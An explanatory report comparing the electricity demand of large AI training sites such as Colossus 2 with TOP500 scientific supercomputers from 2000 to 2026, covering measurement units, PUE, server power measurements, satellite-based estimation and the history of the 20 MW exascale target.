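# The power requirements of AI training clusters compared with conventional supercomputers and data centers, 2000–2026

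## What is being compared, and in what units

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors that work together on one problem. Governments and universities have used supercomputers for decades to simulate weather, nuclear weapons and new materials. More recently, AI companies have built similar machines to train AI models. The largest AI sites need far more electricity than the fastest scientific supercomputers. The fastest scientific supercomputer in November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, draws about 42 megawatts (MW), according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The largest AI site at the end of that month was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. *Data centers*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the power of the site's computing hardware at 1,246 MW. Earlier in November, the record was 1,037 MW, at an Amazon campus in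 Indiana.

Colossus 2 is a clear exception to the common claim that supercomputers, including the clusters that train AI, have stayed in the tens of megawatts for 25 years because each generation did more arithmetic per watt than the last. Its power is about thirty times that of LineShine, which does fit the claim. That ratio is hard to interpret, though, because the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. LineShine's 42 MW is what the machine drew during a benchmark run, while the figure for Colossus 2 is an outside estimate of the most its hardware could draw.

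### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. The watt is the unit of power. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) is a million and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a machine uses when it draws one megawatt for an hour.

A 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, or an average of 1 kW per home. At that rate, a home uses 24 kWh a day and a little under 9 MWh a year. LineShine at full power draws as much as 42,000 such homes, and would use about 370,000 MWh if it ran at that level for a year.

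Two computing jobs can use the same amount of energy but need different amounts of power. A job that draws 100 MW for ten days uses as much energy as one that draws 10 MW for a hundred days (24,000 MWh), so the electricity bill could be the same, but the first needs a grid connection with ten times the capacity. Power lines and generators have to carry the load at every moment, which is why the size of a computing site is usually given in megawatts.

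### Three kinds of facility

Conventional supercomputers are used mainly for scientific simulation. A simulation divides a physical system, such as the atmosphere, an oil reservoir or a warhead, into small cells and computes how each changes from one instant to the next. Governments pay for most of these machines, but the Italian oil company Eni owns two of the ten fastest.

An AI training cluster is a large group of AI chips on one campus, connected by a network that lets them train one model together. The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, or custom designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. During training, the chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. Each chip handles a share of the work and continually exchanges results with the others. Some writers call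 such a cluster an "AI supercomputer", which is a reasonable name based on its design alone.

The servers in general-purpose data centers run many unrelated jobs, such as websites, file storage and company payrolls, and most of these jobs do not need to wait for one another.

Figures for AI sites often cover more than one training cluster. Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings as one AI data center if they have a common owner or operator and contain specialised AI hardware. As a rule of thumb, "neighbouring" means less than 10 km apart, and the buildings need not share a network. Their chips may be training a model, running experiments or answering users' questions. The 1,246 MW for Colossus 2 is therefore the most a single training run there could use, and actual runs may have used far less.

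### Counting arithmetic

Engineers measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A teraFLOP/s is 10¹² FLOP/s, a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵, and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸.

How much work an operation represents depends on its precision, the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number hardly more than one. Simulations mostly need 64 bits, because a small rounding error at one step feeds into millions of later steps. Training an AI model tolerates much lower precision. Epoch AI says in its *Methodology* that, to the best of its knowledge, most training runs for the leading models now use 8-bit arithmetic.

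Lower-precision numbers need less circuitry and less data movement, so the same machine can process more of them per second. In TOP500's published results, El Capitan, an American machine that simulates nuclear weapons, reached 1.742 exaFLOP/s on the standard 64-bit test. It reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.6 times as much, on HPL-MxP, which lets a machine do most of the work at lower precision and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. CHIE-4, a Japanese machine built with recent Nvidia AI chips, scored 24.4 times as high on HPL-MxP as on the 64-bit test. LineShine, which has no GPUs, scored only 3.6 times as high, so it fell from first place on the 64-bit test to fourth on HPL-MxP.

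A speed in FLOP/s, or an efficiency calculated from it, means little unless the precision is known. Comparing an AI chip's 8-bit rating with a supercomputer's 64-bit score can make the AI chip look ten or twenty times as efficient even when the hardware is no different.

### The benchmark and the two lists

The standard 64-bit test is High Performance Linpack (HPL). It gives the machine a set of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns and times how long the solution takes. The rules that TOP500 (2026) publishes for entrants fix the method, LU factorization with partial pivoting. This splits the table of coefficients into two triangular tables, which are easy to solve, and swaps rows along the way to keep rounding errors small. They also fix the number of operations that count:

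(2/3)*n*³ + terms of order *n*²

The score is this number divided by the time taken. Ten million unknowns require about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which a machine running at one exaFLOP/s finishes in eleven minutes. Twice as many unknowns would take eight times as long. The rules forbid lower precision and shortcuts that reach the answer with fewer multiplications, because the formula would then count work the machine hadn't done.

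Every June and November since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the 500 fastest submitted systems by HPL score. Most statements about supercomputer electricity use, including the 42 MW figure for LineShine, come from the power column in its table. That figure dates from the June 2026 list, and according to TOP500 (2026), the top ten did not change in November.

The Green500 ranks the same machines by performance per watt. El Capitan's current HPL score is 1.809 exaFLOP/s at 29.7 MW, or about 61 gigaFLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as about 61 billion floating-point operations per joule.

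The top of the Green500 is a poor guide to the efficiency of the largest supercomputers. Its leader, KAIROS at the University of Toulouse, achieves 73 gigaFLOP/s per watt, but it draws only 46 kW, about as much as 46 homes, and ranks 446th for speed. TOP500 notes that efficiency tends to fall as a system grows, so the smaller of two machines with identical technology has the advantage. Dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power gives only 66 gigaFLOP/s per watt, presumably because the higher figure comes from a separate run with less demanding settings.

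### What the lists leave out

Entry to the TOP500 list is voluntary, and many large machines never appear on it. The project relies on submissions from sites and manufacturers, and checks a random sample of them. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, reports that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycott the list, although some of these sites run the test privately when they commission a machine.

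China's absence from the TOP500 matters most for a history of power. The country stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States put several of its supercomputing organisations under trade restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*. It had 228 machines on the list in November 2019. By 2026 it had 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine is an exception to the halt in submissions, but the list can't rule out that China ran a machine that drew more power than any listed between 2021 and LineShine's debut.

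Company clusters are an even bigger gap in the TOP500. The only machine from a large American AI company in the top ten is Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, and the list gives no power figure for it. Eagle contains 14,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI rates Colossus 2, which is not in the top ten, as the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, about a hundred times as many. AI companies have little to gain by entering, because the test would take their chips away from paying work and measure them at a precision that training hardly uses. A claim based on the TOP500 that supercomputers have stayed in the tens of megawatts therefore covers only machines whose owners chose to submit them.

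There is no official list of AI sites. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite photographs of cooling equipment, building permits and company disclosures. It estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, so a larger site could be missing, though a gigawatt campus is hard to hide. Each power estimate has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even the low end of that range for Colossus 2, 890 MW, is 21 times LineShine's power.

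### Where the meter sits

Power figures also differ in what they include. IT power is the power used by chips, servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power is all the power the site draws, including cooling and the losses in transformers and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0.

The power requirement of ASCI White can correctly be given as 3 MW or 6 MW, depending on whether cooling is counted. The machine, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the fastest in the world from November 2000 to November 2001. The computer used 3 MW, and cooling it took another 3 MW. If cooling was the only overhead, its PUE was 2.0.

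The power column of the TOP500 is meant to cover the computer and exclude the building's cooling plant, so the ASCI White figure to compare with LineShine's is 3 MW. On that basis, power at the top of the list has grown fourteenfold in 26 years. Using the 6 MW figure, which includes cooling, would give only sevenfold growth. Both ASCI White figures are below the claimed tens of megawatts, so that claim is too high as a description of the early 2000s and works better as an upper bound.

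Comparisons among AI sites can also confuse IT power with facility power. Epoch AI assumes by default that facility power is 1.2 times IT power at the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. At 1.2, the Amazon campus with 1,037 MW of IT power needs about 1,244 MW for the whole facility. That is almost the same as the IT power of Colossus 2, so a table that mixed the two measures could show the sites as equal even though Colossus 2 has about a fifth more IT power. These multipliers compare peak facility power with peak IT power. The usual PUE compares energy use over a longer period, often a year, and tends to be slightly lower because cooling works hardest on hot days. Google's PUE averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025.

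A site's power capacity is the most it is equipped to use, which is usually more than it actually draws. An American house that averages 1 kW may have a connection that can supply 48 kW (200 amperes at 240 volts). Data centers run much closer to their limits than houses do, but average consumption at the AI sites in Epoch AI's database is still typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

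If that range holds for Colossus 2, its hardware draws an average of 750 to 1,000 MW, which is 18 to 24 times LineShine's 42 MW. The true ratio is probably a little higher, because LineShine's figure comes from a benchmark that keeps the whole machine busy, and its average draw in ordinary use is likely lower.

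## How a machine's power adds up, from the chip to the electricity meter

Most of the electricity at a computing site goes to the chips, but every chip needs other equipment that also draws power: memory, fans, network switches, power supplies, pumps. Engineers and outside analysts usually start from the number of chips and multiply by a factor for each layer of equipment:

facility power = number of chips × server power per chip × allowance for other hardware × PUE

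Multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip gives the power of the servers. Adding an allowance for switches and storage outside the servers gives the IT power. Multiplying the IT power by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) then accounts for cooling and the losses in the building's electrical equipment.

### The chip and its server

Nvidia's H100 has a thermal design power (TDP) of 700 W. TDP is the manufacturer's figure for the most power a chip draws under sustained load, which is also the most heat its cooling has to remove. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran HPL on H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado and recorded a mean peak of 696 W per chip, just under the TDP. The same chips drew 72.5 W each when idle.

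AI companies often buy H100s in servers of eight. Nvidia rates such a server at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. The eight chips account for 5.6 kW of that, and the other 4.6 kW powers the memory, drives, network cards, fans and the ordinary processors (CPUs) that coordinate the work.

A meter on Nvidia's server counts its twelve fan modules as IT power because they draw from the same supply as the chips. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that the fans are not strictly computing hardware. Replacing them with liquid cooling can make a site's PUE look worse even when the site uses less electricity, because IT power falls while the building's cooling plant has the same heat to remove.

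### Network, conversion and cooling

Switches carry data between the servers, and separate storage machines hold the training data and saved copies of the model. Epoch AI estimates that this equipment adds 14% to server power, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for a newer server.

The grid supplies alternating current at high voltage, but chips need direct current at around one volt, and each conversion along the way also wastes some power as heat. These conversions are unusually well documented for Frontier, the machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that led the TOP500 from 2022 to 2024, because the laboratory built a detailed simulation of it. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (Brewer, Wojda and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. Rectifiers in each rack produce direct current at 380 volts with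 96% efficiency, and a second set of converters lowers it to 48 volts with 98% efficiency. Together they deliver 0.96 × 0.98 = 94% of the power to the servers' circuit boards and lose about 6%.

Water carries Frontier's heat away in three loops. The first runs through metal plates on top of the chips and passes its heat to the second. The second passes it to the third, which ends in cooling towers outside. The simulation treats the 25 pumping units next to the racks as part of the machine. The larger pumps and the tower fans belong to the facility, so their power raises PUE.

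The simulation's figures for each component make it possible to add up what Frontier would draw with every processor at full load:

| Component | Number | Power each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X accelerators | 37,888 | 560 W | 21.2 MW |
| CPUs | 9,472 | 280 W | 2.7 MW |
| Network cards | 37,888 | 20 W | 0.8 MW |
| Memory | 9,472 servers | 74 W | 0.7 MW |
| Solid-state drives | 18,944 | 15 W | 0.3 MW |
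| Network switches | 2,368 | 250 W | 0.6 MW |
| Conversion losses | | | 1.6 MW |
| Pumping units at the racks | 25 | 8.7 kW | 0.2 MW |

Frontier's total is about 28 MW, and Brewer and colleagues calculate 28.2 MW. Accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do most of the arithmetic, take three quarters of it. In the H100 server, they account for only 55% of the rated power, partly because that server has fans and Frontier has none, and partly because the server's rating is higher than the power it actually draws.

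Frontier reaches this 28 MW ceiling only under the heaviest loads. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), its cooling system removes 8 to 28 MW of heat, depending on what the machine is computing.

### A worked example: Colossus

Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, most of them H100s and the rest H200s, which have the same 700 W rating. At 1,275 W per chip, the servers come to 255 MW. If the servers account for all the IT power and the PUE is 1.2, the total for the facility is 306 MW.

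That is very close to the published estimate of about 300 MW from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because their figure is also a calculation. They multiply the chip's TDP by the number of chips, by 2.03 for all other hardware and by a PUE that they set at 1.10 for 2025:

700 W × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

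Their factor of 2.03 includes network and storage, which the simpler sum leaves out. But the simpler sum uses a higher PUE, and the two differences happen to cancel almost exactly.

Adding Epoch AI's 14% for network and storage raises the IT power of Colossus from 255 to 291 MW. The facility then needs 349 MW at a PUE of 1.2, or 407 MW at 1.4, Epoch AI's default for companies other than the largest cloud providers. Two analysts who agree on the number and type of chips can therefore differ by 100 MW in their estimates of facility power because they make different assumptions about the other equipment.

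Pilz and colleagues had power figures from the owners for only 15% of the systems in their dataset and calculated the rest. Where they had both, the reported and calculated values had a correlation of 0.97. But some owners probably report theoretical maximums too, so this agreement doesn't show that either value matches metered power.

### What a server really draws

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power drawn by one of these servers, an air-cooled machine with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They recorded its power at the rack's electrical outlets while it trained two kinds of model. The first was ResNet-152, an image classifier, trained on 50,000 small pictures. The second was a system that answers questions about images, built around the language model Llama 2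 with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They also ran stress tests, designed only to keep the hardware as busy as possible.

| Job | Median power | GPUs busy | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | | | |
| Image classifier, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 36% | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh |
| Image classifier, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 77% | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh |
| Language model | 7.92 kW | 93% | 8 hours | 62 kWh |
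| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 kW | 100% | 1 hour | 8 kWh |
| Stress test, GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 kW | 100% | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh |

The highest reading during training was 8.42 kW, about 18% below the rating of 10.2 kW. The stress test on all processors at once never exceeded 8.48 kW. Ordinary training of the language model came within about half a kilowatt of that, so a more demanding job would have been unlikely to reach the rating.

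Most of the gap between the server's rated and measured power is probably in the equipment around the chips. The tests in Colorado showed that H100s can reach their rated 700 W. If the eight at Brookhaven did so in the stress test, they used 5.6 kW and the rest of the server used about 2.8 kW, compared with the 4.6 kW included for it in the rating. A manufacturer has to rate a server for all its parts peaking at once, perhaps with the fans at full speed in a hot room, and that rarely happens.

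The two image classifier runs both went through the pictures 200 times and differ only in batch size, the number of examples the chips process between adjustments of the model. With batches of 512, the GPUs were busy only 36% of the time, probably because they kept waiting for data. Batches of 4,096 kept them busier and raised the median power by a third, but the job finished in a fifth of the time and used a quarter of the energy. An idle server still draws 1.86 kW, so a server with a low power reading can be wasting electricity.

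One server is a small sample, and training a large model takes thousands. Newkirk and colleagues added measurements that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to an industry benchmark. Its largest runs used 64 servers, or 512 chips. Training a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on all 64 used an average of 7.67 kW per server, slightly less than the single server at Brookhaven. The highest average for any job was 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating, and the highest momentary reading was 8.76 kW. These runs were still far smaller than a cluster of 25,000 servers, and the researchers acknowledge that larger clusters may behave differently.

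If each Colossus server peaked at 8.4 kW instead of 10.2 kW, the servers would draw 210 MW instead of 255 MW. The difference of 45 MW is more than LineShine draws in total. Adding 14% for network and storage and applying a PUE of 1.2 gives about 287 MW for the facility. The original estimate of 306 MW is fairly close to this because it left out the network and storage but overstated the servers' power.

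Ratings are worse as a guide to energy use. Across the jobs they studied, Newkirk and colleagues found that multiplying the server's rating by the running time gave a figure that differed from the measured energy by 37% on average. Using only the chips' TDP, which ignores the rest of the server, gave an average error of 27%. An employee of an electrical utility in Virginia told them that the biggest problem with AI sites was not knowing how much power their computers would use. When a facility claims a rated load of 100 MW, the employee asked, "how much demand is that really?" If the claim is based on server ratings and the whole site is training, average demand would be at most about 76 MW before cooling, according to these measurements.

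Site builders still have good reason to use the ratings, because spare capacity costs some money but an overloaded circuit can shut down a rack in the middle of a job. At Brookhaven, each rack has a 70 kW supply and holds five H100 servers with a combined rating of 51 kW. Latif and colleagues conclude that a sixth server would fit without reducing the intended safety margin, because six servers at their measured peak draw about as much power as five at their rating. Adding up ratings therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the capacity a site needs but overestimates the power it will use.

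### Frontier and Colossus compared

The power per chip can also be calculated from a machine's total power. TOP500's *Frontier* lists 24.6 MW and 9,066,176 processor cores for the current benchmark result. Each server has one CPU with 64 cores and four accelerators with 220 cores each, so the run used 9,604 servers and 38,416 accelerators (slightly more than in the simulation). Dividing the total power by the number of accelerators gives about 640 W each, including their share of the power for the CPUs, memory and network.

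| | Frontier | Colossus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 38,416 | 200,000 | 5.2 |
| Power per accelerator | 640 W | 1,275 W | 2.0 |
| Total | 24.6 MW | 255 MW | 10.4 |

Colossus needs about ten times as much power as Frontier, mainly because it has five times as many chips. Its power per chip is also higher, but the table overstates the difference because it compares a measured average for Frontier with a rating for Colossus. Latif and colleagues measured an H100 server at 8.4 kW, or 1,050 W per chip, which is 1.6 times Frontier's figure. Comparing maximums gives a similar ratio. Frontier's calculated peak of 28.2 MW is 744 W per accelerator, and Colossus's rating of 1,275 W per chip is 1.7 times that.

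This split depends on what counts as a chip. An MI250X is a single package with two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon), and software treats it as two GPUs. If each die counts as a chip, Frontier has nearly 77,000 chips, and power per chip becomes the larger factor. The package is the more natural unit for comparing power, because AMD's 560 W rating covers the whole package, which the server has to power and cool.

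### Estimating a site's power from outside

Companies seldom publish how much power their AI sites draw. Outsiders who know the number and type of chips at a site can estimate its power using the sum above. Epoch AI considers this the more trustworthy method, but the chip count is often secret.

The alternative is to look at the cooling equipment. Nearly all of the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and at most large AI sites the machines that get rid of it stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from its size. They derived the relationship between size and capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. The estimate is then:

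IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, which are not part of IT power.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. But Epoch AI's cooling tower model gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size. The units there were air-cooled condensers, which look similar from above but remove much less heat. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

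Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and double the estimate, depending on how the owner runs it. Where Epoch AI had a reference value, its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of that value, although it also used those reference values to tune the model. Permits for backup generators provide another check, since owners often install enough generators to power the whole site. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

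Epoch AI's overall error, a factor of 1.4 either way, is in line with that spread. If a site's IT power is estimated at 300 MW, the actual figure is likely between 214 and 420 MW, though one site in five would fall outside that range. Facility power is less certain because it also depends on the assumed PUE. The default PUE of 1.4 for ordinary operators is close to the average of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports for data centers of 30 MW or more.

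### How the TOP500 measures power

The power figures for scientific supercomputers come from meters. The measurement rules are in the *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, which the EE HPC WG, a working group on energy-efficient supercomputing, wrote with the TOP500 and the Green500. The figure is the average power during the part of the HPL run that counts towards the speed score. The average matters because power falls during the run as fewer equations remain. On one machine at Lawrence Livermore, it fell by about 8%.

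The rules define three levels of quality:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the servers metered | at least a tenth, or 40 kW | at least an eighth | all |
| Network | metered or estimated | metered or estimated | metered |
| Accuracy of the meter | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Small machines must also meet minimums in kilowatts or servers. At Levels 1 and 2, the laboratory estimates the whole machine's power by scaling up from the servers it has metered. It must choose those servers at random, so that it can't pick the ones that use the least power. Level 1 is lenient for a very large machine, because 40 kW is only a thousandth of a 40 MW system. Frontier's 24.6 MW is a Level 2 measurement.

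These rules replaced looser ones. Scogland and colleagues compared machines at eight supercomputer centers in a study that appears on the working group's page *HPC System Power & Energy Measurement Methodology for Benchmarking*. They found that under the earlier rules, the choice of when to measure could shift a result by up to 20%, and samples that were too small could shift it by another 10–15%. Older power figures on the lists therefore deserve more caution than recent ones.

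The laboratory must measure power where electricity enters the computer, or correct for measuring it elsewhere. The result therefore includes conversion losses inside the racks and the power used by any fans or pumps built into the machine. It is roughly comparable to the IT power of an AI site, except that a laboratory may leave out separate storage that the benchmark doesn't use.

A machine can draw more power than its benchmark average. Frontier's first entry, in June 2022, was 21.1 MW, or 570 W per accelerator, compared with 640 W in the later run. The accelerators are the same model, so either the later run loaded them more heavily or the laboratory measured differently. Pilz and colleagues multiply the TOP500 figures by 1.5 to make them comparable with their estimates for AI sites. That factor is the average ratio of peak to benchmark power among machines for which they had both. For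 Frontier it gives 37 MW, well above the 28.2 MW that Oak Ridge's simulation produces with every processor at full load, so the factor looks too high for at least this machine. The same factor would raise LineShine's 42 MW to 63 MW, about a twentieth of the 1,246 MW that Epoch AI's database gave for Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026.

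## The power of the fastest scientific supercomputers since 2000

Sixteen machines have held first place on the TOP500 since November 2000. The leader drew around 3 MW or less until 2009, first passed 10 MW in 2011 and reached 42 MW in 2026. Each row below gives an HPL score from the machine's time in first place and the power for that run. The last row is an exception. It shows Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which never held first place but draws more power than any other top-ten system except LineShine.

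| First led | Machine | Country | HPL score (petaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | Building's cooling included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | ASCI White | US | 0.007 | 3.0 | No (6 MW with it) |
| 2002 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 0.036 | 3.2 | Probably not |
| 2004 | BlueGene/L | US | 0.478 | 2.3 | Probably not |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | US | 1.03 | 2.3 | Probably not |
| 2009 | Jaguar | US | 1.76 | 7.0 | Probably not |
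| 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.57 | 4.0 | Probably not |
| 2011 | K computer | Japan | 10.5 | 12.7 | Probably not |
| 2012 | Sequoia | US | 16.3 | 7.9 | Probably not |
| 2012 | Titan | US | 17.6 | 8.2 | Probably not |
| 2013 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.9 | 17.8 | No (about 24 MW with it) |
| 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | China | 93.0 | 15.4 | No |
| 2018 | Summit | US | 149 | 10.1 | No |
| 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | 442 | 29.9 | No |
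| 2022 | Frontier | US | 1,194 | 22.7 | No |
| 2024 | El Capitan | US | 1,809 | 29.7 | No |
| 2026 | LineShine | China | 2,198 | 42.2 | No |
| Never | Aurora | US | 1,012 | 38.7 | No |

The oldest power figures are the least reliable. The TOP500 list first included a power column in June 2008, with Roadrunner at 2,345 kW and BlueGene/L at 2,329 kW (TOP500, 2008). By then BlueGene/L had been expanded several times since it first took the lead, and its earlier versions drew less power. TOP500 also added the Earth Simulator's 3.2 MW figure years after that machine had lost first place.

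TOP500's power figures should exclude the building's cooling plant, but early entries were submitted under loose rules and rarely specify what the site metered. In 2008, Computerworld called Roadrunner a 3 MW system, about 0.7 MW above its TOP500 figure. The higher number may include cooling, or it may be a rounded figure for the machine at full load. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee and co-founder of the list, visited Tianhe-2 in 2013 and reported 17.6 MW for the computer alone and 24 MW with cooling.

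### An uneven climb

LineShine draws about 14 times as much power as ASCI White did, and all of that growth came after 2008. Roadrunner, in 2008, was about 140 times as fast as ASCI White but drew slightly less power. From Roadrunner to LineShine, power grew 18-fold in 18 years, or about 17% a year.

New record holders often drew less power than the machines they replaced. Sequoia was about 1.5 times as fast as the K computer and used less than two thirds of the power. Summit was 1.6 times as fast as TaihuLight and drew a third less power, mainly because it did most of its arithmetic on GPUs, which TaihuLight lacked. But two years later Fugaku, which also had no GPUs, took the lead while drawing three times as much power as Summit.

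Half of the sixteen leaders drew less than 10 MW. "Tens of megawatts" fairly describes most leaders from 2011 on if the threshold is 10 MW, but only the last four, all from 2020 or later, if it is 20 MW. No leader has reached 50 MW, so the claim is correct as an upper bound on the listed machines, but their power has not stayed roughly the same.

Even the upper bound may not last, because the fastest machine will draw more than 100 MW by around 2032 if power keeps growing at the rate since Roadrunner. Starting from Roadrunner makes growth look faster, since it drew unusually little power for its speed. Starting from Jaguar, a year later, gives growth of about 11% a year and moves the date to around 2034. Both dates are based on a handful of machines that governments ordered one at a time, so a single decision by the US or Chinese government could move them by years.

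### What held power down

By 2008, people in the field expected supercomputers to need much more power. *New Supercomputer Top 500 List Tracks Power* (Miller, 2008) reported Dongarra's view that future machines might need as much as 100 MW. It also projected that systems under development at Oak Ridge would have an annual power bill of more than $30 million when they started up in 2012. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $30 million would pay for an average draw of 34 MW.

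Oak Ridge started up Titan in 2012, and it drew 8.2 MW in the benchmark. Drawing that much power for a year would cost about $7 million at the same electricity price. The forecast may have covered several machines and their cooling, but it looks far too high for what the laboratory ended up running.

Dongarra warned in Computerworld that without attention to power, "building bigger machines will be prohibitive." Electricity was still fairly cheap compared with the hardware. Roadrunner cost around $100 million, and its electricity cost about $2 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or perhaps $4 million if cooling doubled the bill, as it did for ASCI White. *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) says that by 2008 such systems cost more to run than to buy and maintain. It cites an article about data centers in general, and the claim can't be right for the machines at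 the top of the list.

Electricity bills rose as the machines grew. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Fugaku uses 1.7 million MWh over seven years, which would cost $171 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That implies an average draw of 28 MW, close to Fugaku's benchmark figure, so the estimate probably assumes the machine is busier than it really is. At the same price, running LineShine at full power would cost about $37 million a year.

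A public laboratory pays for electricity from a budget that a government sets, and a faster machine brings in no revenue to cover a larger bill. Money spent on electricity can't be spent on staff or the next machine. The laboratory also has to commit to a machine's size, which affects its electricity bills for years, long before it knows what its future budgets will be.

A building's wiring and cooling also limit how much power a supercomputer can use, and adding capacity takes years. Before El Capitan arrived, Lawrence Livermore spent about $100 million to raise its computing center's electrical supply from 45 to 85 MW and nearly triple its cooling capacity. The center needs more than El Capitan's 30 MW because it runs other large machines, and an old machine usually has to keep working while engineers install and test its successor.

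### Where the 20 MW target came from

The best-known limit on a supercomputer's power is the US Department of Energy's target of 20 MW for an exascale machine, which performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The number goes back at least to the *ExaScale Computing Study* (2008), which a panel under Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame wrote for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The panel took 20 MW as the limit for a machine that fills a data center and asked whether anyone could build an exascale machine within that limit. The panel's most aggressive design needed about 67 MW.

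The Department of Energy, which owns Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, adopted the number in its planning. Shalf, Dosanjh and Morrison (2010), three researchers at the department's laboratories, described the main constraints in *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*. An exascale machine had to cost less than $200 million, draw less than 20 MW and arrive in 2018, but its designers could choose nearly everything else.

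The usual explanation for the 20 MW target is the cost of electricity. Planners estimated that a megawatt costs about $1 million a year, or 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, powering a 20 MW machine would cost $100 million over five years, half the purchase price of the hardware. Powering a 100 MW machine would cost $500 million over the same period, two and a half times the price of the hardware. A target of 15 or 30 MW would have been about as easy to defend, since the 20 MW figure does not reflect a physical limit.

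An exascale machine with the performance per watt of Roadrunner, one of the most efficient machines of its day, would have drawn about 2,300 MW. To meet the target, engineers had to cut the power needed for a given speed by a factor of more than 100. Many doubted that they could. Benhari and colleagues cite a 2011 forecast that an exascale machine would need up to 100 MW, even with accelerators.

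### Which machines met it

Five machines on the list have reached one exaFLOP/s. The power and scores below come from TOP500's June 2026 results, and the last column shows their ratio.

| Machine | HPL score (exaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | MW per exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 42.2 | 19.2 |
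| Aurora | 1.012 | 38.7 | 38.2 |

The 20 MW target can be read as a limit on a machine's total power or on its power per exaFLOP/s. Of the five machines, only JUPITER Booster, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, draws less than 20 MW in total, and all three of the department's own exascale systems draw more. Every machine except Aurora meets the limit per exaFLOP/s.

Frontier nearly met the limit on the stricter reading. It became the first exascale machine on the list in June 2022, four years later than planned, scoring 1.102 exaFLOP/s at 21.1 MW, about 5% over the 20 MW limit. Benhari and colleagues round this to "only" 20 MW, which is reasonable given how far off the earlier forecasts were. Frontier's power has since risen by 17% and its score by 23%, so it is now further over the limit but uses less power per unit of speed.

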